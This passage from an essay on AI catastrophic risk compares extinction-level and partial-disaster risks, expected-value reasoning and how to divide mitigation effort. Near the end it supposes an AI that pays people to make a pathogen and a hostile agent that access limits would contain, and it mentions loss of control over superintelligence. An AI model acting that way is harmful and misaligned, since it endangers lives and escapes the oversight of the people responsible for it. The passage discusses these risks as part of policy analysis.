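Others object to basing decisions on very small probabilities. With a trillion future lives at stake, a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction outweighs a 10 per cent chance of 50 million deaths. But nobody can distinguish a one-in-100,000 chance from one in ten million, and the second figure would reverse the ranking. A safety measure might itself carry a tiny risk of causing extinction, for instance by giving one government too much power, and the same arithmetic would make a guess about that risk decisive.

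This objection is convincing against estimates of one in a million but much weaker against estimates of 0.38 or 3 per cent, which are larger than many risks that people insure against. At those probabilities, extinction also outweighs the 50-million-death disaster without counting any future lives. The argument about future generations matters most to people who think the risk is very low, whose estimates are also the least reliable.

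### Where the effort would go

According to Saeri and colleagues' summary, international guidance on risk management advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then divide their effort in proportion to the expected harm. But the value of that effort depends on how much harm it prevents. Cutting a 0.38 per cent risk of extinction by a tenth would prevent about 3 million expected deaths, while halving a 10 per cent risk of 50 million deaths would prevent 2.5 million. The better project could therefore depend on which risk people know how to reduce.

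Barrett and Baum want research on superintelligence catastrophe to be a significant priority. Another work, cited in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues for spending first on peripheral systems and "savant software" (programs that are powerful at a few tasks) instead of on hypothetical superintelligence.

The tournament's participants disagreed less about spending than about probabilities. Hadshar reports that when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks. They may therefore have favored AI in the other cases because they thought it was underfunded, rather than because they thought it was the greatest danger.

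Someone who worries mainly about partial disasters would spend more on detecting epidemics, protecting power grids and keeping AI away from nuclear decisions, while someone who worries mainly about total ones would spend more on aligning and controlling very capable systems, and might support stopping their development. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that can either race to superintelligence or pause. In their model, pausing is in each country's own interest when the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the value of winning. A government that considered only recoverable disasters might never estimate the harm to be that large.

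The two views can conflict over accidents. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who hope for a ban on dangerous research should practise "accident leveraging", which means trying to turn an accident or near miss into support for a ban. People with this aim may favour rules that hold companies liable after an accident over licences that prevent one. For anyone concerned with partial disasters, this is dangerous, because the accident might kill millions and never lead to a ban.

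Many measures reduce both risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that one AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards on the model can reduce several dangers at once. Such safeguards include alignment training, protection against theft of the model, and filters on what users ask and what the model answers. With practical, affordable measures of all kinds, the experts expected the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 to fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent. For AI misalignment, they expected a fall of 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent. These figures are opinions, and the survey deliberately left the measures vague, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

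Checks on orders of synthetic DNA would obstruct both a terrorist and an AI that was paying people to make a pathogen. Limits on what AI agents can access would contain both an error-prone agent and a hostile one. If hospitals, power companies and governments kept enough trained staff to work without AI, they would recover sooner from a faulty model, and people could more easily take back decisions they had handed over to AI.
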